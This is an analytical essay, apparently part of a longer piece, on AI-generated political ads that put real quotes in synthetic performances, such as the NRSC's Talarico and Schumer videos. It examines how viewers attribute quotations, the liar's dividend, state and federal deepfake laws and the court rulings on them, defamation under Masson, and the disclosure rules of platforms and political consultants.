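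*Metadiscourse as Unquotation* (Shan 2012), a set of lecture slides, gives an example of how listeners decide what to attribute to the person quoted. Alice wants to show Ben what George asked and how timidly he asked it. She speaks English, although George spoke French, and uses her own pitch instead of a man's. Ben knows not to attribute the language or the pitch to George. If Alice also titters and smirks while quoting him, Ben understands that she is commenting on George, not imitating him.

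Clark and Gerrig's theory helps the NRSC up to a point. If every quotation is selective, no campaign can quote an opponent without adding or omitting something. *Quote … Unquote* (2006), a paper on quotation in arguments that draws on their work, also points out that people often quote others directly as evidence that the person quoted holds an opinion and can be held accountable for it, which is what the NRSC says it is doing.

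But the theory also shows what is wrong with the Schumer ad. Ben can separate Alice's smirk from George's question because the smirk is on Alice's face. In the ad, the NRSC's opinion of Schumer appears as a smirk on Schumer's own face, so a viewer can't tell which parts of the performance depict him and which are the committee's comment, unless the viewer already knows that the committee made up the whole performance.

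The Talarico ad contains both kinds of comment. A second voice whispers "white men," which may be unfair to Talarico, but viewers can hear that somebody is mocking him and are unlikely to attribute the whisper to him. When the AI Talarico says "So true, so true," however, the mockery is in his own voice.

A traditional narrator is also like Alice. However menacingly he reads "Every day gets better for us," he is obviously not Schumer, so viewers can discount the menace. The comparison with scary voices and red text fails because viewers know whose bias those older techniques express, even though the techniques are at least as biased.

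### Actors who spoke for public figures

Human actors have sometimes made that harder. *The March of Time*, a radio program that *Time* magazine launched in 1931, re-enacted the week's news with an orchestra and actors who imitated Franklin Roosevelt, Adolf Hitler, Huey Long and many others. Some of the lines came from real statements, but the writers also made up dialogue for scenes that no reporter had recorded. By the standard applied to the Talarico ad, the program contained many added remarks.

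Regular listeners knew the program was a dramatization, because it presented itself as one and because microphones couldn't have been present at so many private conversations in so many countries. Someone who tuned in halfway through a speech by the president had far fewer clues that the voice was an actor's. Roosevelt spoke on the radio himself, and his White House eventually asked the program to stop imitating him. The closest equivalent among the ad's viewers is someone who stops scrolling in the middle of the Talarico video, after the narrator's introduction.

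Performances of real quotes on British television were much more faithful. From October 1988 to September 1994, the government barred broadcasters from carrying the voices of people speaking for several groups in Northern Ireland, including Sinn Féin, the Irish republican party linked to the IRA. Broadcasters could still report the words, so news programs showed interviews with Gerry Adams, Sinn Féin's president, while an actor spoke his words, sometimes closely matching his lip movements.

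Almost everything that viewers might have believed about Adams from the dubbed footage was true, although a brief description makes it sound like a deep-not-so-fake made by hand. He had said those words on camera, in that place, with that expression on his face. Only the voice was somebody else's, and the actor or producer could listen to the original before recording the replacement. An actor could still have made him sound warmer or more sinister than he was, but viewers could see his real face, which limited how far the performance could stray from the original.

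British viewers also generally knew about the substitution. Captions and presenters often mentioned it, and the restrictions were a long-running news story. By 1994 it was familiar enough for the BBC comedy *The Day Today* to parody it, with a Sinn Féin spokesman who has to inhale helium before he speaks. Broadcasters also used actors to convey Adams's words despite a government ban, while the NRSC cloned Schumer and Talarico to damage them.

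People can be misled by a performance even when they know it is one. A listener who knew that *The March of Time* used actors could still come away with a wrong impression of what Huey Long was like in private. Similarly, a viewer could understand that the NRSC had generated the AI Talarico and still believe that the real Talarico was delighted with his old posts. To avoid being deceived by a real-quote ad, viewers need to know who is performing, and they need either some reason to think the performance is fair or enough information to ignore it.

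### Denying real recordings

Nate Persily of Stanford Law School told Walker that he worries more about bad actors being able to call something real a deepfake than about AI-made media duping people. Farid told NPR that politicians who post deceptive deepfakes take a risk themselves, since the public will have good reason to question their real videos too.

The *liar's dividend* is researchers' term for the benefit a politician gets from falsely calling something fake. Politicians do try this. In September 2025, Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated, although the White House had already told reporters that it showed maintenance work. Trump then joked about blaming AI if something really bad happened.

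The best experimental evidence comes from Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, who ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using real political scandals and invented responses from the politicians involved. Politicians who falsely called a story misinformation kept more support than those who stayed silent or apologized. The false claims worked against written reports but largely failed against video. The researchers ran the experiments before convincing fakes became so easy to make, and politicians may now find it easier to dismiss real videos.

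People sometimes doubt real footage, as they did with the wrongly labeled bribery video in the Bristol experiments and the genuine Obama clip that many Democrats rejected. Neither study tested whether seeing one synthetic quote makes people doubt the next real recording, so it isn't known whether these ads have that effect.

Real-quote ads could make denial easier than other deepfakes do. If a campaign invents a statement, the target can say that the video is fake, and voters can correctly conclude that he never said it. If the statement is real, the same reply is still true, but many voters will wrongly draw the same conclusion. The target would then also be paltering, or misleading people with a true statement, and could use the NRSC's own video as evidence.

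For example, a voter who had heard that the NRSC's video was fake could later see real footage of Talarico saying "God is non-binary" in the Texas House and dismiss that too. A candidate could deliberately encourage this mistake by saying, truthfully, that the NRSC's video was made with AI.

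## Do the rules on political deepfakes cover real quotes?

Many probably do, because they usually cover depictions of things a person did not say *or do*, and Talarico never read his old posts aloud in front of a Texas flag. But the rules that fit these ads best tend to have other gaps. Some apply only in the weeks before an election, some allow the ads if they carry a brief label, and federal courts have blocked laws in two states on free speech grounds.

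The policy tracker MultiState counted 31 states with laws on political deepfakes in its July 2026 survey, *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*. The advocacy group Public Citizen had counted 30 in May, when Maryland joined the list, according to Biometric Update's *Election deepfake laws spread across US ahead of 2026 midterms*. MultiState's total seems to include California and Hawaii, where courts have intervened. Most of the laws let a campaign run a deepfake with a disclaimer, and they usually apply only in the 90 days before an election. MultiState says Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer.

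### Does "say" include writing?

Reporters routinely write that a politician "said" something on X. A lawyer for the NRSC could therefore argue that Talarico did say the five passages in the ad, so a rule against showing things he "did not say" does not cover them. The other side would answer that the ad shows him reading the passages aloud, which he did not do. The second argument is stronger where a rule covers conduct as well as speech. But courts normally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor, so a ban that covers only false speech might not apply to an accurate quote.

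Maryland's new law is probably the most favorable to a sponsor with real quotes. Biometric Update says it forbids people to knowingly or recklessly use a deepfake "to produce materially false information." Talarico did post those sentences, so a prosecutor would have to treat his apparent delight as false information, which is a much less natural use of the words.

None of this is a defense for the added remarks, such as "So true, so true," which Talarico neither said nor wrote. Most of these rules apply to a video with even one invented event, so the NRSC weakened its legal position on the 143 real words by adding 30 of its own. The Schumer ad has no added remarks, so it would be a much better test of whether a real quote is a defense.

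### Texas and the action that did not occur

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751*, passed in 2019, amended section 255.004 of the state's Election Code to make it a crime to create a "deep fake video" and cause its publication or distribution within 30 days of an election, with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maker must have created the video "with the intent to deceive," and it must appear to show a real person "performing an action that did not occur in reality," a test that does not depend on the word "say."

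Reading posts to a camera is an action, and it never happened, so quoting real posts is no defense on that point. The real quotes could still help the NRSC on intent, since its staff could say they were trying to inform voters about genuine posts. They would also point to the AI label and the narrator's promise of a "dramatic reading." A prosecutor would stress how faint the label was and how lifelike the figure looked. The state would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, which seems difficult when the ad's makers disclosed in writing that they had used AI.

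The NRSC didn't need any of these arguments in March because, as Dale reported, the law applies only in the month before an election. The committee released the ad on March 11, nearly eight months before the general election and 76 days before the Republican runoff, in which Talarico was not a candidate. The statute's phrase, "within 30 days of an election," could also be read to cover the 30 days after the March 3 primary, when the ad appeared, but it would be strange for a law about influencing elections to ban videos released after the voting is over.

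It is less clear whether the offense covers an old video in October. The offense is creating a deepfake and causing its publication or distribution inside the window. A sponsor who paid to promote the March ad again in October would fit that description, but one who had only left it on YouTube might argue that the publication took place in March.

In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 401* would have deleted the 30-day limit, the NRSC's simplest defense. Another Texas bill that year would have removed the requirement of intent to deceive and covered any action "that the person did not perform." Together, the bills would have made the March ad very hard to defend under the statute, though not necessarily under the Constitution. Neither change seems to have become law. Dale still described both limits in March 2026, and on October 31 KWBU's *Texans grapple with AI campaign ads, and what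 they say about candidates* (2026) described political deepfakes as legal in Texas except in the last 30 days before an election.

In the fall, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic nominee for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick, over two AI attack ads, according to Freemon and Dial (2026) in *Criminal complaint filed against Texas Lt. Governor Dan Patrick over AI attack*. Leggio (2026), in *In lieutenant governor race, Vikki Goodwin says Dan Patrick ads are illegal*, reports that Goodwin relied on the state's ban on deceptive video close to an election and that Patrick's side called the ads obvious parodies.

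Both reports date from September 22, 42 days before the election, so the complaint came too early unless the ads were still running after October 4. There is no sign that a charge followed, or that any court has ruled on an AI ad from October 2026. The parody defense would also be a poor fit for the NRSC, because a parodist wants viewers to understand that the target never said the words, and the NRSC keeps insisting that he did.

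Shamy (2026), in *Inside the New AI Slop Era of Texas Politics*, called Texas a testing ground for the limits of election law and free speech. The state's deepfake ban might not survive a serious court challenge. In 2023, a Texas appeals court held a neighboring part of section 255.004 unconstitutional because it was too broad and infringed on First Amendment rights, according to the National Law Review. That part made it a crime to misrepresent who was behind a campaign message. The deepfake offense is narrower because it requires a realistic false scene and a deceptive purpose, but it also punishes political speech based on its content.

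### Minnesota and the speech nobody engaged in

The Minnesota Legislature's ban, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, as it stood in 2025, covers a recording so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it shows speech or conduct of someone who "did not in fact engage in such speech or conduct." The ban applies only if the sponsor lacks the person's consent, intends to hurt a candidate or influence an election, and knows that the recording is a deepfake or recklessly disregards the possibility.

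Minnesota's law would probably cover a Minnesota version of the Talarico ad. The sponsor could argue that Talarico did engage in "such speech" because posting is a form of speech. But "such" refers to what the video depicts, which is a man talking to a camera, and reading the posts aloud is also conduct. The Schumer case is harder to decide. He presumably did say his six words aloud, so the invented conduct would be the setting, the expression and the repetition of the line.

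A 2024 bill in the Minnesota Legislature would have added a test of whether viewers came away with a "fundamentally and materially different understanding" of the speech or conduct than they would get from the "unaltered, original version." The 2025 statute does not include it. A jury could apply this test to a doctored recording by playing both versions. The test would be much harder to apply to a deep-not-so-fake, because the original is a printed quote with no performance to compare.

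The statute also excludes fakes that depend on another person's ability to impersonate the target. A campaign could have an actor read an opponent's posts in a convincing imitation without committing this crime, even if viewers were just as badly misled. The exclusion would cover the voice actor in Mills's ad against Platner and might cover the one in the 2022 ad about Bo Hines.

If an ad does qualify, a first offense normally carries up to 90 days in jail or a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offense within five years carries up to five years in prison. A convicted candidate for state or local office forfeits the nomination or the office. The person depicted can also ask a court to stop the ad's distribution, which would probably matter more during a campaign than a later conviction.

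#### The challenges in court

Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies under the name Mr Reagan, challenged the law together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. In July 2024 Kohls had posted a video in which an AI version of Vice President Kamala Harris's voice made absurd confessions. Elon Musk shared it on X without saying it was a parody, and Franson shared Musk's post. Kohls and Franson argued that the law violates the First Amendment and has no exception for parody.

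The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, left the law in force on February 9, 2026, without deciding whether it is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reprints much of the opinion. The judges held that Kohls's video was not a deepfake under the statute because he had labeled it "PARODY," a sign to viewers not to take its statements as facts. He was therefore not at risk under the law. Franson's unlabeled post was arguably illegal, but Franson had waited 16 months to sue, after voting for the law as a legislator.

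The NRSC's "AI generated" label would not protect it in the same way. A viewer who reads "parody" knows not to attribute the words to Harris, but a viewer who reads "AI generated" can't tell from the label whether the target said them. Rodriguez's public comments also encourage people to attribute every word to the target. The label would help the NRSC more on the narrower question of whether a reasonable person would think a camera had filmed the scene, provided that person would notice the label.

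Franson's case also shows that the same video can be lawful when its maker posts it with a label and arguably unlawful when someone else shares it without one. The NRSC put its labels inside the picture, so they remain when the video is reposted unless someone crops them out.

Musk's company X Corp. has brought its own case. Weld (2025), in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*, reports that in December 2025 a judge denied X's request for an early ruling because X had not shown that the law could harm it. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that the judge also threw out a claim under Section 230, the federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and did not address the First Amendment. The Eighth Circuit later refused to rehear Kohls's case, and the trial court was holding it for possible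 coordination with X's case, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers.

### California and the "authentic record"

California's AB 2839 described what is wrong with a deep-not-so-fake better than any other state law did. It covered media that would "falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record" of what it depicts. Under that test, it doesn't matter whether Talarico wrote the posts, because the ad looks like a record of him reading them, which never happened. The law applied only if the media also showed a candidate doing or saying something he had not done or said, and was reasonably likely to harm his reputation or electoral prospects.

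A federal judge ruled against California's AB 2839 in August 2025, in a case brought by Kohls, The Babylon Bee (a satirical site) and another humorist. In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the judge accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that the state has a compelling interest in dealing with them. But a state that restricts political speech because of its content must use the least restrictive means available, and the judge held that California had not. The law also punished deepfakes that hurt candidates but not those that helped them, and it let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue.

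The judge's argument that a large disclaimer "would kill the joke" for humorists is weaker when applied to real quotes. The NRSC is not joking about the quotes, and a notice that the footage is fake would leave its stated message intact. But the judge also held that any law forcing people to add political statements must pass the same strict test, and that a burdensome label requirement can fail even if the label is accurate. California's required text was so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos.

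The judge also preferred fact-checking and counterspeech to a ban, and mentioned the crowdsourced notes that X attaches to posts. These can work against an invented quote because "he never said it" is a complete answer. A useful note on the Talarico ad would be harder to write, because it would have to confirm that the posts are real but deny that he read them aloud, in a few words, to people who may read only half of it. PolitiFact did this in one sentence. The difficulty is a reason to write better corrections, but perhaps not enough of a reason to punish the speaker.

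The judge also found the phrase "reasonably likely to harm" a candidate's prospects too vague, because a fake video of someone calling for open borders might put off some voters and please others. This objection applies fully to the NRSC's ads. If a Democratic strategist like Flugrath and the NRSC can disagree about whether the Talarico ad hurts its target, a sponsor can't easily know in advance whether an ad is legal.

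The injunction protects only the people who sued. In theory, someone could still use AB 2839 against the sponsor of a real-quote ad in California, but the sponsor would cite this ruling and probably win. California's other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to block deceptive election content. The same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, permanently blocked that law because it conflicts with Section 230 (*Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655*, 2025). California has appealed, and Cahill (2026), the law firm representing X, filed its answer in March 2026. The appeal briefs described in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) concern only AB 2655.

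Hawaii lost a similar case in early 2026. Between February and Election Day, its Act 191 covered recklessly distributing AI media that showed a candidate in speech or conduct that never happened. According to State and Fed (2026), a compliance firm, the court found the law too broad and too vague, and held that the required disclaimer would change the speaker's message. The court suggested that Hawaii rely on literacy campaigns and existing defamation law.

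### States that require a label

Maine's governor, Janet Mills, signed a disclosure law in March 2026, while she was running against Platner. The NRSC released its ad with an AI-generated Platner the next month, before the law took effect. The Bangor Daily News reported that the ad already carried a disclosure in its lower right corner.

The Maine Ethics Commission followed with its guidance, *Disclosure Statements for Misleading Candidate Images* (2026), on August 5. The rule applies to an ad that deceptively shows a candidate "saying or doing something that they did not say or do." It also applies to an ad altered so that a reasonable person would get a "materially different understanding or impression" of the candidate's appearance, action or speech. This second test is useful for real quotes because, even if a lawyer persuaded the commission that Talarico had "said" his posts, the AI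 version's delight would give viewers a materially different impression of how he regards them.

An ad that meets either test must carry a standard statement that it contains "manipulated or altered" audio, video or images. On television, the letters must be at least 4% of the picture's height and stay on screen for at least four seconds. The notice must not be easy to overlook, which would probably rule out the faint text in the Talarico ad. But in an 85-second video, a sponsor could meet the time requirement by showing the notice for four seconds, then show the AI speaker without it for more than a minute.

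The bigger gap is that Maine's rule covers only paid communications. An online ad counts only if somebody paid to place or promote it, so a committee that posted a video on its own X account without paying to promote it would not need the notice. The ad must also urge people to vote for or against a candidate, or appear close to the election. The guidance does not make clear whether the rule covers candidates for the US Senate.

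The Maine Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Bangor Daily News that the law "threatens free speech" and that Maine could already deal with "genuinely deceptive political conduct." The second claim is reasonable for invented statements, which defamation law can sometimes cover, but less convincing for deep-not-so-fakes, whose sponsors usually have a good defense against a defamation claim.

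A Vermont law signed in March 2026 requires deceptive election media to carry a statement that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur," which is awkward wording for real quotes. State and Fed's summary gives the full text. The NRSC could object that Vermont would be forcing it to cast doubt on a true quotation, a stronger complaint than the usual one that disclaimers are ugly. Vermont could reply that the statement is still accurate because it covers "speech or conduct" and the conduct, at least, did not occur. A court might accept this, though few viewers would read a disclaimer so carefully.

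Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 that requires a notice on political ads made "entirely or partially with generative artificial intelligence," according to State and Fed. Nobody has to decide what a politician said to apply it. The Schumer and Talarico ads would both need the notice, and so would an honest ad with an AI-generated sunset. The rule is easy to apply because it covers ads whether or not they are deceptive, but that also makes it harder to justify as a way of preventing deception.

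### Federal law

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces a decades-old law against "fraudulent misrepresentation." It bars candidates and their agents from falsely presenting themselves as speaking or acting for another candidate in a way that damages that candidate. In 2023, Public Citizen asked the commission to make a rule applying the law to deepfakes. The commission declined in September 2024 and instead issued an interpretation confirming that the law applies whatever technology a campaign uses.

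The FEC's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation does little to restrict AI-generated videos that use real quotes. It concerns false claims about whom a speaker represents, and both NRSC videos carried the committee's logo. Even if viewers mistook the AI Talarico for the real one, the FEC would have to find that the sponsor had fraudulently posed as acting for him. The accuracy of the quotes would hardly matter to that finding. The main provision also applies only to candidates and their employees and agents, so it may not cover a national party committee or a super PAC such as Never Back Down at all.

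The Federal Communications Commission proposed in July 2024 that broadcasters announce when a political ad contains AI-generated content. Like Tennessee's bill, the proposal would have applied to AI-generated content even if the quote was real. It would not have applied to videos posted only online. Brendan Carr, a commissioner who had voted against the proposal, became chairman in January 2025.

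Congress has considered a broader ban, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Josh Hawley introduced in 2023. It would prohibit materially deceptive AI media about federal candidates, covering media that would lead a reasonable person to believe in "appearance, speech, or expressive conduct" that the candidate never exhibited. A grin is expressive conduct, so this wording fits the Schumer ad better than most state laws do, though Schumer was not up for election in 2026. Susan Collins was an early cosponsor, which suggests that her campaign's distaste for "materially deceptive" ads, after the NRSC attacked Platner on her behalf, was more than a convenient phrase.

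In June 2026, Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* still called the practice "largely unregulated" and reported that Democrats wanted federal rules if they won back Congress. Dale reported that Senator Andy Kim of New Jersey had responded to the Talarico ad by calling for protections "not just for politics, but for all Americans that could be targeted." Any federal ban would face the same First Amendment objections as California's.

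#### Can states regulate ads about Senate candidates?

Minnesota's statute expressly covers federal candidates, but federal campaign finance law overrides state law "with respect to election to Federal office." Courts have often read that phrase narrowly, so states can still punish ordinary fraud or theft by a federal campaign. A required notice on a Senate ad is closer to what federal law already regulates, such as statements of who paid for the ad. If a state tried to apply its deepfake law to the NRSC, the committee would probably argue early on that federal law overrides it. That argument would help the NRSC because a court could accept it without deciding whether the ad deceived anyone.

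There is also a political effort to override state AI laws in general. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. In May 2026 Biometric Update described a growing debate about whether Congress should override state laws with a national framework. Supporters say that a patchwork of state rules is costly and slows innovation. Public Citizen objects that Congress would wipe out the only existing election safeguards without replacing them. The Texas ban, at least, still seems to have been in force in the last days of the 2026 campaign.

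### Could Talarico or Schumer sue for defamation?

A defamation claim requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official must also prove *actual malice*, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Minor inaccuracies don't count if the gist is true. Talarico therefore could not win damages for the five passages, however badly they hurt him, because he wrote them.

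The Supreme Court considered altered quotations in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, sued the journalist Janet Malcolm over a profile that quoted him calling himself an "intellectual gigolo." Those words appeared nowhere in the more than 40 hours of taped interviews. The Court held that deliberately altering a person's words amounts to knowing falsity only if the alteration results in "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement."

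That rule protects a journalist who tidies up grammar, but it also means that accurately quoted fragments can be grounds for a lawsuit. In one disputed passage, Masson described how the archives' director had urged him to keep quiet about his firing, and concluded that the director "had the wrong man." On the tape, Masson said the director had offered him several inducements, including a chance of getting his job back. Malcolm left some of these out, so Masson seemed to be boasting that he was the wrong man to do "the honorable thing." The Court thought a jury could find the difference material.

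The justices also said that a false quotation can do harm even when the truth of the quoted statement doesn't matter, because the "manner of expression" may suggest a bad trait or "an attitude the speaker does not hold." They were writing about printed words, but "manner of expression" closely fits the complaint about Schumer's grin. No court seems to have decided whether a fabricated delivery of accurate words can count as an altered quotation. The table applies *Masson*'s reasoning to the parts of the Talarico ad.

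| Question | The quoted posts | The delighted reading | The added remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it false? | No | Yes, because he never read them to a camera | Yes |
| Does it materially change his meaning? | Probably not, although the ad splits up a thread | Arguably, if viewers take the delight as his present attitude | "So true, so true" might; most of the others hardly could |
| Could it damage his reputation? | Yes, but with true words | Perhaps | A little |
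| Did the NRSC know it was false? | Not applicable | It knew that AI had made the scene | It knew of no source for them, as far as anyone has shown |

The added remarks are the easiest part to prove false but one of the hardest to win damages for. Few people would think less of Talarico because he supposedly said "Oh this one is touching." His strongest claim would be over "So true, so true," which follows the passage about radicalized white men. But he has since stood by the principles in his posts, so the NRSC could argue that the gist was accurate. That argument would be weaker if he had renounced the posts, as Platner did with many of his.

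As a public official, Schumer would have to prove that the ad made a false statement about him. Punchbowl published no recording, so he or the reporter would have to testify that he hadn't gloated. A jury might also decide that the grin was the NRSC's legally protected opinion of his remark, even though the committee put it on his own face.

Both men would also have to address the AI labels. The Court said in *Masson* that readers might not take quotation marks literally if a work openly presents itself as a docudrama or a re-creation. The NRSC would say that "AI GENERATED" and "dramatic reading" likewise showed viewers that they were watching a re-creation. Its opponents would reply that a label can inform only the people who notice it, and would call Farid as a witness.

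Even a good case would be decided too late to help a candidate. Malcolm's profile appeared in 1983, and a jury did not find for her until 1994. The California judge listed defamation and privacy claims among the existing remedies that made AB 2839 unnecessary, but those remedies would rarely help the target of a deep-not-so-fake. A defender of the ruling can fairly reply that the First Amendment is supposed to make it hard to punish people for attacking politicians with their own words. In that case, the argument for striking down the law has to rest on the value of that speech rather than on its targets' ability to sue.

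Magalhaes's complaint that the NRSC used Schumer's face and voice without permission suggests another claim, under the *right of publicity*, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Schumer would have a good case against a company that used his clone to sell a product. The right would probably not help him against the NRSC, because courts allow much more freedom in political speech.

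### Platforms and political consultants

Private companies don't have to satisfy the First Amendment when they write rules for their own sites, and two of the largest, Google and Meta, wrote broad ones. In November 2023, Google began requiring election advertisers to disclose synthetic content that "inauthentically depicts" real people or events. A fabricated reading of a real quote is still inauthentic. Meta's rule, which dates from January 2024, requires disclosure when a political ad uses realistic AI media to show a real person "saying or doing something they did not say or do."

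Meta's rule also covers realistic depictions of an event that "allegedly occurred" if the media is not a true recording of it. This fits the Schumer ad better than almost anything in state law. Schumer gave Punchbowl the quote, so an interview of some kind occurred, but the NRSC's footage is not a recording of it. An advertiser who argued that Schumer had said the line would still have to disclose the AI.

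These rules only require disclosure, so they would not have kept either ad off Facebook or Google. They also apply to paid advertising, while the NRSC posted the Schumer video for free. YouTube has a separate rule for realistic synthetic uploads, which explains the notice it showed with that video.

X has a rule against "media that may deceive or confuse people and lead to harm," according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's page on the Minnesota case. Klobuchar accused the Harris parody of violating it. A viewer could well be confused about whether Talarico had read his posts aloud, but showing that harm would follow is much harder. Musk, who owns X, had shared the Harris parody himself, so a campaign would have little reason to expect strict enforcement.

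The consultants who make political ads have stricter rules on paper. In May 2023, the board of the American Association of Political Consultants condemned deceptive deepfakes as a violation of its code of ethics. Members who sign the code promise to avoid "false or misleading attacks" on an opponent and to document their criticisms "accurately and fully." A member who quotes an opponent accurately could still break the code if the attack is misleading. It is hard to say that an ad documents its criticism "fully" if it quotes Talarico on radicalized white men but leaves out the three mass shootings he was responding to.

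The code binds only the association's members, and its penalties are professional rather than legal.
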